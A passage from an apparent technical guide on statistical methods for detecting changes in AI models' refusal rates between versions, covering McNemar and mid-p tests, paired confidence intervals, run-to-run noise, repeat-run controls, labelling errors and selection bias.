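A one-sided test counts only the splits that lean in one named direction. This halves the exact p-value whenever the observed flips lean that way, so a 7–1 split gives 0.035 instead of 0.070. The test is legitimate if the evaluator named the direction before seeing the results and would treat a change in the other direction the same as no change. For example, a release rule might block a model only if it now answers more harmful requests, in which case a model that answers fewer is released just as an unchanged one would be.

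Most model updates don't meet the second condition. A developer who worries about new compliance usually also wants to know about new refusals, so the two-sided test is appropriate. An evaluator who looks at the results first and then tests in the direction they lean is in effect running both one-sided tests, which can double the rate of false alarms from the stated level. A one-sided exact p-value can also equal a two-sided mid-p value. Both are 0.031 for a 5–0 split, so evaluators have to state which one they are reporting.

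### How often each test raises a false alarm

The type I error rate of a test is how often it finds a change when the true net change is zero. For a test at the 5% level, this rate should be about 5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated it for five tests in 9,595 scenarios, which combined 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 success rates (here, refusal rates) and five strengths of association between the two answers in a pair. In each scenario, they added up the probabilities of all possible tables instead of simulating a sample of them.

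| Test | Mean type I error | Highest | Scenarios above 5% | Mean with 35 to 60 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.01% | 3.67% | none | 2.10% |
| Asymptotic, with continuity correction | 1.90% | 3.57% | none | 1.96% |
| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | none | 3.74% |
| Exact unconditional | 3.73% | 4.95% | none | 4.08% |
| Asymptotic | 4.30% | 5.37% | 29% | 4.35% |

The exact test's error rate stays so far below 5% because flips come in whole numbers, so the p-value jumps from one possible split to the next. With ten flips, a 9–1 split is significant and an 8–2 split is not, so the chance of a false alarm is 2.1%. With eight flips, only an 8–0 split is significant, and the chance is 0.8%. With five or fewer, no split is significant, so the chance is zero. The number of flips varies from sample to sample, and the overall error rate is the average of these chances across samples.

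In the constructed example, if the true flip rate were 25% and both directions were equally likely, the exact test with 40 prompts would give a false alarm 2.2% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the mid-p test and 4.3% for the asymptotic test.

The asymptotic test's error rate exceeded 5% in 52% of scenarios with 65 to 100 pairs, but in only 3.7% of those with 10 to 30. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the common rule of reserving the test for large samples. Small samples often have too few flips for any split to be significant, which keeps the error rate down. The excess was slight, with a maximum error rate of 5.37%.

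Fagerland and colleagues caution that their grid covers the whole range of success rates evenly, which gives a lot of weight to rates near 0% or 100%, where flips are rare. They expect average error rates in real studies to be closer to 5% than the table suggests. The ranking of the tests is more reliable because it was largely consistent across the scenarios.

### The dispute over the exact test

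From these results, Fagerland and colleagues conclude that researchers should never use the exact test or the asymptotic test with continuity correction. They recommend mid-p for general use, and the asymptotic test where small but frequent breaches of the 5% level are acceptable. On this view, both halves of the 25-flip rule are wrong. They object mainly that a conservative test misses real changes. They cite a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, in which seven developed over-reactive airways and one stopped having them. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. Averaged over the cases they tried, the exact test needed 49 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 25 percentage points, while mid-p needed 43.

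Other statisticians give the opposite advice. *McNemar Chi-square and Exact test for Matched Pairs*, in the manual for the statistics package StatsDirect, calls the exact test preferable to McNemar's original. Fay and Lumbard (2020), in *Confidence Intervals for Difference in Proportions for Matched Pairs*, argue for a test whose type I error never exceeds the stated level, and warn that asymptotic versions may exceed it in small samples.

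Mid-p's false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in Fagerland and colleagues' scenarios, but that rate is an average over the number of flips. The exact test keeps the rate at or below 5% for every possible number of flips, while mid-p exceeds 5% for some. With exactly eight flips, mid-p counts a 7–1 split as significant, and a fair coin gives a split at least that lopsided 7.0% of the time. With 16 flips, its false alarm rate is 7.7%. Other cases bring the average down, such as seven flips, where the rate is only 1.6%.

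Someone who has seen eight flips could reasonably care only about the 7.0%, because the number of flips is already known and doesn't indicate which direction is more likely. The average matters more when judging a testing procedure that a team will use hundreds of times, and by that standard the exact test wastes more than half of its permitted error.

The exact unconditional test is less common, but it guarantees the average error rate while being much less conservative. It considers every table that n prompts could produce, including tables with a different number of flips from the one observed, and takes the largest p-value over all possible true flip rates. In the scenarios, its mean error rate was slightly closer to 5% than that of mid-p, and it gives a p-value of 0.035 for the 21 children. Its drawback was limited software support. Fagerland and colleagues found it in only one commercial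 package in 2013, whereas mid-p can be calculated with a single line in a spreadsheet.

Mid-p is the better default for most comparisons of model behaviour, because missing a real change is usually as bad as reporting a false one. The exact test makes more sense when a decision depends on the result and someone could challenge the error rate, for the same reasons that favour a Clopper–Pearson interval over a Wilson interval. The evaluator has to choose the test in advance. Someone who runs both tests on a 7–1 split and reports the lower p-value has the error rate of mid-p, whatever they call the test.

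### Intervals for the net change

A p-value doesn't tell a reader how large the net change could be. The simplest interval for (c − b)/n is the Wald interval, the observed net change plus or minus 1.96 of the paired standard deviations calculated earlier:

(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n)/n

For five flips each way among 40 prompts, the square root is √10, or 3.16, and the interval is 0 ± 15.5 percentage points. Wrongly treating the two runs as separate samples would widen it to ± 20.9 points.

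The Wald interval for the net change has the same faults as the Wald interval for a single rate. It has zero width when there are no flips, and it can extend past 100 points when the net change is very large. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, gives an example in which 98 of 100 pairs flip in one direction and none in the other, and the upper limit is 100.7 points. The interval can also contradict McNemar's test. If eight of the 40 prompts flip one way and two the other, the Wald interval runs from 0.2 to 29.8 points, which excludes zero, but McNemar's test gives an asymptotic p-value of 0.058 and an exact one of 0.109.

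Newcombe shows that a "conditional" interval for the net change performs badly, even when it is built from a good interval for the share of flips in one direction, such as Clopper–Pearson. If L and U are the limits for the share of flips towards refusal, the conditional interval runs from (2L − 1) × (b + c)/n to (2U − 1) × (b + c)/n. The formula uses the observed flip rate as if it were the true one, so it leaves out an important source of uncertainty. If all the flips are towards refusal, U is 100% and the upper limit equals the observed net change, as though the true change could not be any larger.

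**Newcombe's interval** combines two Wilson intervals, one for each refusal rate. In the example, both rates are 35%, and the Wilson interval for 14 out of 40 runs from 22.1% to 50.5%, which is 12.9 points below the rate and 15.5 points above it. For two separate samples, the evaluator would square these distances, add them and take the square root. Newcombe subtracts a term for the correlation between the two runs:

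√(12.9² − 2φ × 12.9 × 15.5 + 15.5²)

Here φ measures how closely the two sets of labels agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none beyond chance. When ad is larger than bc, Newcombe's preferred version is

φ = (ad − bc − n/2)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

with φ set to 0 if the top line would be negative. The example gives (189 − 25 − 20)/364, or 0.40, and the interval is plus or minus 15.7 points. The n/2 matters because without it φ can equal 1 when there are no flips, and the interval may again have no width.

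**Tango's interval** extends Wilson's idea to pairs. For each possible true net change λ, Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, finds the two directional flip rates, q_b and q_c, that differ by λ and fit the data best. Those rates then supply the standard error:

z = (c − b − nλ)/√(n × (q_b + q_c − λ²))

The limits are the two values of λ at which z is 1.96 and −1.96. When λ is 0, the best-fitting rates are equal and the formula becomes McNemar's asymptotic test, so the 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the asymptotic p-value is below 0.05. Finding the limits originally required a computer search, but *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a guide for SAS users, reports that direct formulas now exist.

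**Agresti and Min's adjustment** is the easiest of the improved methods to do by hand. In *Simple improved confidence intervals for comparing matched proportions* (2005), they add half an imaginary prompt to each of the four cells, making n + 2 prompts in all, and then apply the Wald formula. The SAS guide describes a similar adjustment by Bonett and Price, who add a whole flip in each direction and also raise n by 2. (The guide's formula has a misprint, with the number of pairs that responded both times in place of one of the flip counts.)

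**Fay and Lumbard's interval** is designed to exclude zero if and only if the exact test rejects the null hypothesis. Numerical checks support their conjecture that its coverage never falls below the stated level, but they have not proved it. Computing the interval requires software, and the R function *mcnemarExactDP* does this.

### What happens when b or c is zero

The methods agree closely when both flip counts are moderate and diverge when one or both are zero. The table gives 95% limits in percentage points for three sets of results from 40 prompts. The second set includes nine prompts refused both times, and the third includes 14.

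| Method | b = 5, c = 5 | b = 0, c = 5 | b = 0, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −15.5 to 15.5 | 2.3 to 22.7 | 0 to 0 |
| Conditional exact | −15.6 to 15.6 | −0.5 to 12.5 | 0 to 0 |
| Newcombe | −15.7 to 15.7 | 1.0 to 24.0 | −5.4 to 5.4 |
| Tango | −16.6 to 16.6 | 2.6 to 26.1 | −8.8 to 8.8 |
| Agresti and Min | −15.5 to 15.5 | 1.1 to 22.8 | −4.7 to 4.7 |
| Bonett and Price | −16.2 to 16.2 | 0.1 to 23.7 | −6.6 to 6.6 |

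In the middle column, the conditional interval stops at the observed change of 12.5 points, while the others extend well past 20 points. In the last column, Tango's limits are ±z²/(n + z²), or ±8.8%. Wilson's method gives the same 8.8% as the upper limit for the flip rate when nothing has flipped. This makes sense because the net change can't be larger than the flip rate.

Newcombe's limits in the last column, unlike those from the other methods, depend on how the unchanged prompts divide between refusals and compliance. In Newcombe's example, with 54 pairs and no flips, the interval is plus or minus 6.6 points if all the pairs fall into the same cell and plus or minus 3.5 if they divide evenly. The Newcombe interval for a refusal evaluation with no flips would therefore be narrower if the model refused half the prompts than if it answered them all, which is hard to justify when the evidence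 about flips is the same.

Newcombe tested ten methods at 9,100 combinations of sample size and true rates, with 10 to 100 pairs. Nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true difference only 85.4% of the time on average, and conditional exact intervals 78.2%. For both, coverage fell as low as 0.06% when flips were so rare that nearly every sample had none, because a sample with no flips gives a zero-width interval that misses a small but real change. Newcombe's interval averaged 96.7% coverage and never fell below 90.3%.

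The Wald interval did better in Tango's simulations than in Newcombe's. With 30, 50 or 80 pairs and both kinds of flip possible, its coverage was between 91.7% and 94.6%, compared with 94.6% to 96.5% for Tango's own interval. Tango used larger samples than many of Newcombe's. Tango also replaced any sample that had no flips with one that had a flip in each direction, which removed the worst cases for the conditional methods. When one kind of flip was impossible, Wald coverage fell to 80.0% with 30 pairs, while coverage for Tango's interval was too high, at 98.4%. Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated samples, so differences of about one percentage point mean little.

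The Wald interval is tolerable in conditions like those of the constructed example. If the true flip rate were 12.5% in each direction, 93.0% of intervals from 40 prompts would contain the true net change of zero. The other methods are most worth using for minor updates, which cause few flips.

### Matching the interval to the test

A report that gives a p-value from one method and an interval from another can contradict itself. The SAS guide's example has 46 pairs, with 15 flips in one direction and 6 in the other. The Wald, Newcombe and Tango intervals all exclude zero, though Tango's lower limit is only 0.04 points. The asymptotic test also finds a significant change (p = 0.0495), but the exact test does not (p = 0.078). A report that combined the exact test with Tango's interval would therefore give a non-significant p-value beside an interval that excludes zero. An evaluator can avoid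 this by reporting Tango's interval with the asymptotic test, or Fay and Lumbard's interval with the exact test.

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge of audio quality with human raters on the same deliberately damaged clips. The comparison covered 48 combinations of defect and rating scale, each with at most eight clips. Intervals that treated the AI and human results as independent showed a significant difference in seven combinations, but the exact paired test confirmed only two of them. The researchers attributed the drop to the stricter paired analysis.

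Pairing can't fully explain why an interval and the exact test disagree. When clipping distorted the sound of the eight clips, the AI judge lowered its "naturalness" score on four and the human raters lowered theirs on none. Because the humans' result was the same on every clip, there is no correlation to correct for, and Newcombe's paired interval is identical to the one for separate samples, about 7 to 78 points. It excludes zero, and so would Tango's. The exact test doesn't reject the hypothesis of no difference, because a 4–0 split gives a p-value of 0.125, the lowest possible with four disagreements. In a case like this, the methods disagree because the exact test is more cautious, and eight clips are too few to settle the question.

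### Five flips in each direction

For the constructed example, the exact p-value is 1, because every possible split of ten flips is at least as uneven as 5–5. The mid-p value is 0.88, which is lower only because it leaves out half of the 24.6% probability of a 5–5 split. An even split always gives a mid-p value below 1, so the missing 0.12 is not even slight evidence of a change.

Five of the ten flips (50%) went towards refusal, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for that share runs from 19% to 81%. Ten flips are therefore too few to rule out that flips towards refusal are about four times as common as flips towards compliance, or about a quarter as common. Some software reports the same information as an odds ratio, the share divided by one minus the share, which here is 1 with limits of 0.23 and 4.3.

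A p-value of 1 is therefore compatible with a substantial net change, since the Wald limits of 15.5 points either way correspond to about six prompts in 40. In a trial of two ways to disinfect contact lenses, only one of the 44 patients had a different result under the two methods. The one-sided p-value was 0.5, and the investigators concluded that the methods were equivalent. Tango calls that inference unacceptable, because failing to find a difference doesn't establish that there is none.

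Nor does the p-value contain any information about how many prompts changed. The test takes the number of flips as given and asks only how they divide, so every even split gives the same result:

| Flips each way, out of 40 prompts | Exact p-value | Flip rate | Wald limits for the net change | Share of flips towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | ±6.9 points | 1% to 99% |
| 5 | 1 | 25% | ±15.5 points | 19% to 81% |
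| 14 | 1 | 70% | ±25.9 points | 31% to 69% |

The number of prompts that did not flip has no effect on the p-value either. Five flips each way among 4,000 prompts would also give a p-value of 1, but the flip rate would be 0.25% and the Wald limits for the net change would be within 0.2 percentage points of zero.

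## Separating changed behaviour from run-to-run noise

In the constructed example, 10 of the 40 prompts changed label after the update, but the table can't show that the update caused any of those changes. Some or all may be ordinary variation between runs of the same model.

### How an unchanged model can produce the same table

Suppose that a model refuses a particular prompt with probability p on every run, and that one run has no effect on another. The probability that it refuses on the first run and complies on the second is p(1 − p), and the probability of the reverse is the same. The chance that two runs differ is therefore

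2p(1 − p)

If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, two independent runs will give different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). This is zero for a prompt that the model always refuses or always answers, and reaches its maximum of 50% when p is 0.5. Even a prompt that the model refuses nine times out of ten will flip in 18% of pairs of runs on average.

Now suppose the model always refuses 4 of the 40 prompts, always answers 16 and refuses the remaining 20 half the time. On average, two runs of this model will put five of those 20 prompts in each of the four cells of the table. Adding the 4 constant refusals and the 16 constant answers gives expected counts of 9, 5, 5 and 21, the same as in the example. The number of flips would vary from one pair of runs to another, falling between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time.

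A model with a fixed answer to every prompt would give the same table if the update permanently reversed ten of those answers, five in each direction. The update would then have changed a quarter of the model's decisions, whereas in the first case it had no effect.

The refusal rate doesn't help to tell these cases apart. If the model refused each of the 40 prompts with a probability of 35%, the expected number of flips would be the 18.2 calculated earlier for unrelated runs. If it always refused 14 and always answered 26, there would be none. In general, the expected flip rate for an unchanged model is

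2 × [p̄(1 − p̄) − V]

where p̄ is the average refusal probability and V is the variance of that probability from prompt to prompt. The number of refusals gives an estimate of p̄ but no information about V, so the evaluator has to measure the noise directly.

Run-to-run noise raises the flip rate, because flips in both directions count towards it. It does not shift the net change on average, because the two directions are equally likely when the model's behaviour on a prompt has not changed. McNemar's test therefore remains valid, although the extra flips make it less sensitive.

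### How much noise researchers have measured

Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, on 25,282 benchmark questions that evaluators normally run at temperature zero. They then repeated the evaluation in four ways that should not, on paper, affect the answers:

| Second run | Scores that flipped | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 1.31% | +0.02 points |
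| One graphics processor in place of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 points |
| Older model of graphics processor | 2.73% | +0.14 points |
| Different software for running the model | 2.76% | +0.08 points |

Repeating the same command flipped about 330 scores but changed the number of correct answers by about five. If refusals were equally noisy, an evaluator with 40 prompts would expect about one flip, and ten flips would be very hard to explain by chance.

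They may not be equally noisy. Kübler and colleagues tested one model in this way and ran each variant once, so their figures don't show how much the 1.31% itself would vary. They also scored answers only as right or wrong, so a wrong answer replaced by a different wrong answer did not count as a flip. The flip rate also depends heavily on temperature. For a separate experiment on 12,032 questions, they chose a temperature of 0.3 because it flipped about 20% of scores on each run, not far below the 25% in the constructed example.

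In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested refusals by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each request was run five times, with different random seeds, at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, the label varied across the five runs for between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts at temperature 0, and for between 12.6% and 23.6% at temperature 1.

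These rates are higher than a comparison of two runs would give, because five runs offer more chances to vary. With only two labels, a prompt is 1.9 to 2.5 times as likely to vary across five runs as to differ between two, so two runs at temperature 1 would differ on very roughly 5% to 13% of Larsen's prompts. The partial compliance label also adds flips. Across all 20 runs of each prompt, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once, but this fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. The models refused most of these requests consistently, and the least stable requests were mainly for copyrighted text, so a set of borderline prompts would probably flip more often.

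Larger commercial models also vary from run to run. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, studied whether refusing a large request makes a model more likely to grant a smaller one. To find suitable prompts, Jordan gave six models 7,664 benchmark prompts once each. Jordan then gave each model the prompts it had refused, except the clearly harmful ones, four more times at the provider's default settings. Two other models judged each reply. A prompt counted as mixed if the judges agreed on at least three of the four replies and those replies included both a refusal and a non-refusal. The share of mixed prompts ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol (9 of 462) to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (105 of 702).

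Jordan's design makes these shares awkward to use as flip rates. Jordan reran only the prompts that a model refused at first, so there is no matching figure for prompts that it answered at first. A prompt refused once and then answered four times in a row would not count as mixed, even though its label changed. The rule also drops prompts on which the judges often disagreed, which tend to be borderline. Under the loosest labelling rule Jordan tried, the share rose to between 21.8% and 34.5%, depending on the model. Jordan advises readers to treat the shares as orders of magnitude and not to rank models by them.

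Some systems have no measurable noise. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, reran a small model that chooses between listed options instead of writing text, changing only the order of the questions and how many it processed at once. None of 2,294 decisions changed. Published noise levels range from zero to a third of prompts, so an evaluator can't assume that one model's noise level applies to another.

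### Whether flips can have a null hypothesis

Kübler and colleagues conclude from their reruns that "there is no principled way to formulate a null hypothesis about flips". They want to know whether compression makes a model less accurate, and McNemar's test has a null hypothesis for that question, which is that the flips split evenly between the two directions. The flip rate has no equivalent, because flips happen even when nothing has changed, which rules out zero, and there is no theoretical basis for choosing another value. They therefore object to treating a fixed flip rate, such as 5%, as a sign of damage. One compressed version of the 8B model had a flip rate of 8.7% with no loss of accuracy, so a 5% threshold would have wrongly classed it as damaged.

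This argument is convincing against fixed thresholds but weaker against a comparison, because an evaluator can run the old model twice and measure how often the results differ. The null hypothesis is then that the new model's results differ from the old model's first run no more often than the old model's second run does. With this second run, called a repeat-run control, the evaluator doesn't need to know the noise level in advance.

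Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, asked two models 2,400 multiple-choice questions and compared compressed versions of each model with the original. As a control, they restarted the server with identical settings and asked every question again. One compressed version of the smaller model answered 51 questions differently from the original, while restarting that version changed its answers to 5. They report the excess as 1.9 percentage points, with a bootstrap interval from 1.3 to 2.5.

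The control has to match the set-up under test. Another compressed version of the same model changed 21 decisions. Restarting the original on the same software changed none, so the 21 flips are a clear effect of compression. Comparing them with the noisiest restart, which changed 20 decisions, would make them look like noise, but that restart involved different software and a different form of compression.

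### An exact test with three runs

The comparison uses two runs of the old model, A1 and A2, and one run of the new model, B1. It includes only the prompts on which A2 and B1 have different labels. Because there are only two labels, A1 must match exactly one of these runs on each prompt. If the update changed nothing, all three are runs of the same model, so A1 is equally likely to match either A2 or B1.

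Let s be the number of these prompts on which A1 matches A2, and t the number on which A1 matches B1. Under the null hypothesis, s follows a binomial distribution with s + t trials and probability one half. The p-value therefore comes from the exact McNemar formula with s and t in place of b and c.

The two explanations of the constructed example, which give the same before-and-after table, now give different results:

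| Pattern of labels | Ten stable reversals | No change, 20 prompts at p = 0.5 (average) |
|---|---|---|
| All three runs agree | 30 | 25 |
| Only B1 differs (s) | 10 | 5 |
| Only A2 differs (t) | 0 | 5 |
| Only A1 differs | 0 | 5 |

Ten stable reversals give a split of 10–0 and a p-value of 2/1,024, or 0.002. The unchanged model averages a 5–5 split, which has a p-value of 1.

The difference s − t also estimates the excess flips. A1 and B1 differ on the prompts where either B1 or A1 is the odd one out, and A1 and A2 differ on those where either A2 or A1 is. Subtracting the second count from the first removes the prompts where A1 is the odd one out and leaves s − t. An evaluator can compute an interval for (s − t)/n with any of the methods for a net change. For the ten reversals, the Wald interval is 25 ± 13.4 percentage points.

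With 40 prompts, the test will often miss real change that is mixed with noise. Suppose that five stable prompts reverse and ten others are coin tosses both before and after the update. The old and new runs would again differ on ten prompts on average, half of them because of the update. A typical result would be 7–3, which has a p-value of 0.34.

### A change that three runs can't detect

The three-run test has a less obvious weakness. Write p_A for the probability that the old model refuses a prompt and p_B for the new model's probability. The chance that A1 and B1 differ is p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A), and the chance that A1 and A2 differ is 2p_A(1 − p_A). Subtracting one from the other gives the expected excess for that prompt:

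(p_B − p_A)(1 − 2p_A)

If p_A is 0.5, the excess is zero whatever the new model does, because the old model's answers are then like coin tosses and disagree with any other set of answers half the time, even a perfectly consistent one. The excess can also be negative. When the refusal probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, a new run agrees with an old run more often than two old runs agree with each other.

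This allows a third explanation of the constructed example. Suppose the old model refused each of 20 prompts with probability one half, and the new model always refuses ten of them and always answers the other ten. The expected table is again 9, 5, 5 and 21. The update has made the model's behaviour consistent on half the prompts, but the expected three-run split is 5–5, the same as for no change.

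A second run of the new model, B2, solves the problem. The useful prompts are those with exactly two refusals among the four runs. The two refusals can fall in six pairs of runs, and if nothing has changed, all six are equally likely. In two of the six, both refusals come from the same version. So the null hypothesis is that both refusals come from the same version in a third of these prompts. Any real change in a prompt's refusal probability raises that share, so a one-sided binomial test is appropriate.

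| What happened to the model | Expected table (a, b, c, d) | Expected three-run split | Prompts dividing by version, with four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9, 5, 5, 21 | 5–5 | 2.5 of 7.5 on average |
| Ten stable answers reversed | 9, 5, 5, 21 | 10–0 | 10 of 10 |
| Twenty coin tosses settled, ten each way | 9, 5, 5, 21 | 5–5 | 5 of 5 on average |

Under the null hypothesis, the probability of ten out of ten is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.00002, and that of five out of five is 0.004. The fourth run requires another 40 responses, which is worthwhile for most evaluations.

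### What the runs must have in common

Both tests assume that an old run and a new run are interchangeable apart from the update. But two old runs can easily resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the model. If the evaluator uses the same random seed for both, or the provider returns a stored answer to a repeated request, A2 may be a copy of A1. The control then shows no noise, and every chance difference in B1 looks like a real change. Each run needs its own seed and newly generated answers.

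The server can have the same effect. Blagojevich and Sunderland started one compressed version of their larger model three times with identical settings. The second and third starts disagreed on only 4 of 2,400 decisions, but each disagreed with the first on 22. They could not identify the cause, but the first start, unlike the others, had prepared its calculations from scratch and worked through longer lists of questions.

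If we label the second and third starts A1 and A2, and the first B1, the three-run split would be at least as lopsided as 20–2, with a p-value of about 0.0001, although the model was the same throughout. The evaluator should therefore restart the server for every run or for none, and alternate old and new runs where possible. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend repeating the run more than once and reporting the noisiest pair, because an evaluator who had compared only the second and third starts would have understated the noise by a factor of more than five.

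Both tests also need prompts that are independent of one another, as the intervals for a flip rate do. The old model has to be available too, so a control run is best collected before the update. Jordan notes that eight of the nine models in the study had names that did not refer to a fixed version, so anyone repeating the work would be testing whatever version the provider offered at the time.

Kübler and colleagues' objection still partly applies here, because the evaluator has to decide what counts as changing nothing. On a fully reproducible system, an exact repeat used as the control produces no flips, so every flip after the update is an effect of the update. That effect may still be trivial, since a rounding difference could tip a model that was almost evenly balanced between refusing and answering. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that swapping one component of the software for another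 that does the same calculation changed 10 decisions in one model and 14 in the other. A developer who considers such a swap harmless could use it as the control instead of an exact repeat. The null hypothesis would then be that the update changes no more answers than a harmless change does, which is harder to reject than a null hypothesis of no flips.

### Asking each prompt many times

Three or four runs can show that behaviour changed on some prompts, but not which ones. To identify them, the evaluator has to run each prompt many times on both versions and compare the two refusal rates.

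Fisher's exact test is suitable for a single prompt. Suppose the old model refused a prompt in all 10 of its runs and the new model refused it in none of its 10. If the update had no effect, the 20 runs are interchangeable, and the 10 refusals were equally likely to fall in any of the C(20, 10) = 184,756 possible sets of 10 runs. Only two of those sets, the 10 old runs and the 10 new runs, are this extreme, so the p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.00001.

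Smaller shifts are much harder to establish:

| Refusals before | Refusals after | Fisher's exact p-value | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/10 | 0/10 | 0.00001 | Flips |
| 10/10 | 6/10 | 0.087 | Stays "refused" |
| 7/10 | 3/10 | 0.18 | Flips |
| 6/10 | 4/10 | 0.66 | Flips |

An unchanged model that refuses a prompt half the time would often produce a gap as large as a fall from 7 refusals to 3. Testing all 40 prompts separately at the 5% level would also produce up to two false alarms on average. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) lowers the threshold for each prompt to 0.00125. A fall from 10 refusals to 2 meets this threshold, with a p-value of 0.0007, but a fall from 10 to 3 does not.

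An evaluator can test whether the prompts changed as a group by combining their results. In the main experiment, Jordan ran 60 prompts ten times in each condition, calculated the change in compliance for each prompt and averaged the 60 changes. The p-value comes from a sign-flip test, which reverses the signs of those changes in every possible combination and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one. The test counts each prompt once, so it doesn't treat ten runs of one prompt as ten separate prompts.

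Opposite changes cancel in this average, as they do in the net change. To detect changes in both directions, an evaluator can square each prompt's change, add up the squares, and compare the total with the totals obtained by randomly shuffling each prompt's 20 labels between the old and new versions. A total near the top of the shuffled totals is evidence that at least some prompts changed, even if the overall refusal rate did not.

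Many evaluators instead reduce each prompt's repeated runs to a majority label and build the usual two-by-two table from these labels. This removes some noise. If the model refuses a prompt 80% of the time, two single runs differ 32% of the time, while two majorities of five runs differ only 11% of the time. But if the model refuses a prompt 50% of the time, two majorities differ half the time, however many runs go into them.

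Majority labels also hide changes that users would notice. In the table above, the prompt that went from 10 refusals to 6 keeps its label, although users now get an answer 40% of the time instead of never. The prompt that went from 6 to 4 counts as a full flip, although there is almost no evidence that the behaviour changed.

Larsen measured how well a few runs predict the majority label for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature zero, a single run matched the majority of five for 98.7% of prompts. At temperature 1, a single run matched for 90.3%, and the majority of three runs matched for 94.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the runs being checked were among the five that formed the majority. Larsen recommends a single run at temperature zero and more at higher temperatures. That is reasonable for labelling one model, but comparing two versions requires the refusal counts themselves.

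### Mistakes by the labeller

Labelling errors can also look like flips. Suppose all 40 prompts get the same kind of response before and after the update, and the labeller mislabels each response independently with probability 3%. A false flip occurs when exactly one of a prompt's two labels is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%. The evaluator should expect about 2.3 false flips across the 40 prompts, with a 91% chance of at least one.

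Larsen measured part of this error directly, using responses that were identical, character for character, in different runs. The labelling model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and to 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. At the Qwen rate, 40 prompts would produce about 1.4 false flips. The labeller ran at its default temperature of 1, which Larsen thinks probably contributed. An evaluator can reduce this noise by setting the labeller's temperature to zero where possible and labelling identical responses only once.

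A repeat-run control accounts for random labelling errors, as long as the labeller treats every run the same way. It does not account for errors that depend on the style of the response if the update changes that style. Jordan compared the judges' labels with a common shortcut that looks for typical refusal phrases at the start of a response. The shortcut gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which phrases its refusals more conversationally, the shortcut gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. If an update moved a model from one style to the other, the shortcut would record many flips in one direction even if the model's decisions had stayed the same. The control would not reveal this error, because both of its runs would be in the old style.

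To check the two judges, Jordan labelled 100 responses by hand, choosing mostly difficult ones. The judges agreed with each other on 89 of them and matched Jordan's label on 81 of those 89. In 7 of the 8 mismatches, the judges had recorded a refusal or partial answer where Jordan saw compliance. Errors that go mostly in one direction can shift the refusal rate as well as add flips.

Rereading only the responses that flipped biases the flip rate downwards, because it removes false flips but can't recover real ones that the labeller missed. Whoever rereads them should also check a sample of the prompts that did not flip, without knowing which version produced which response.

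Jordan separates the model's refusals from blocks by the provider's filter, which evaluators often attribute to the model. On the first pass through the 7,664 prompts, Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and the filter stopped another 794 requests before or during the response. If both count as refusals, a change to the filter will look like a change to the model.

### Choosing prompts by their first answer

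To find out whether an update has reduced unnecessary refusals, developers often start with the prompts that the old model refused. In the constructed example, this means keeping 14 prompts and dropping the other 26. The model refuses 9 of the 14 on the second run, so refusals appear to have fallen by 36%. But the five prompts that flipped towards refusal were among those dropped, so only the flips towards compliance are counted.

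For the unchanged model with 20 coin-toss prompts, the selection causes all of this fall. The 14 refusals consist of 4 prompts that the model always refuses and, on average, 10 that it happened to refuse the first time. On average, it will answer 5 of those 10 on any later run. If the developer had kept the 26 answered prompts instead, the same model would have appeared to become stricter, with 5 new refusals and no new compliance. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of items selected for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again. It especially affects b/(a + b), the share of earlier refusals that became answers.

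Jordan discarded one analysis for this reason. It covered only prompts that the model had refused on a single earlier run, and with no real effect at all the expected result would have been about 36% rather than zero. (The match with the constructed example is a coincidence.)

The bias can also run the other way. On prompts that drew mixed answers across the four repeat runs, the models complied 42.3% of the time in those runs but only 23.1% of the time when Jordan asked again. Jordan attributes the drop to how the prompts were selected. The models refused most of these prompts most of the time, and a prompt could enter the set only if it drew at least one compliant reply, so the set over-represented prompts that had drawn more compliance than usual by chance. Anyone who used 42.3% as the "before" figure for an update would have concluded that the update made the models much stricter, even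 if it had no effect.

The remedy is to choose the prompts with one run and use a fresh run of the old model as the baseline. Jordan did this in the main experiment, choosing prompts that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four screening runs and then measuring the baseline again. In the constructed example, the developer would use run A1 to choose the 14 prompts and then compare A2 with B1. If nothing had changed, A2 and B1 would each contain about 9 refusals out of 14, and flips would be equally likely in either direction.

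## What published comparisons found when they counted flips

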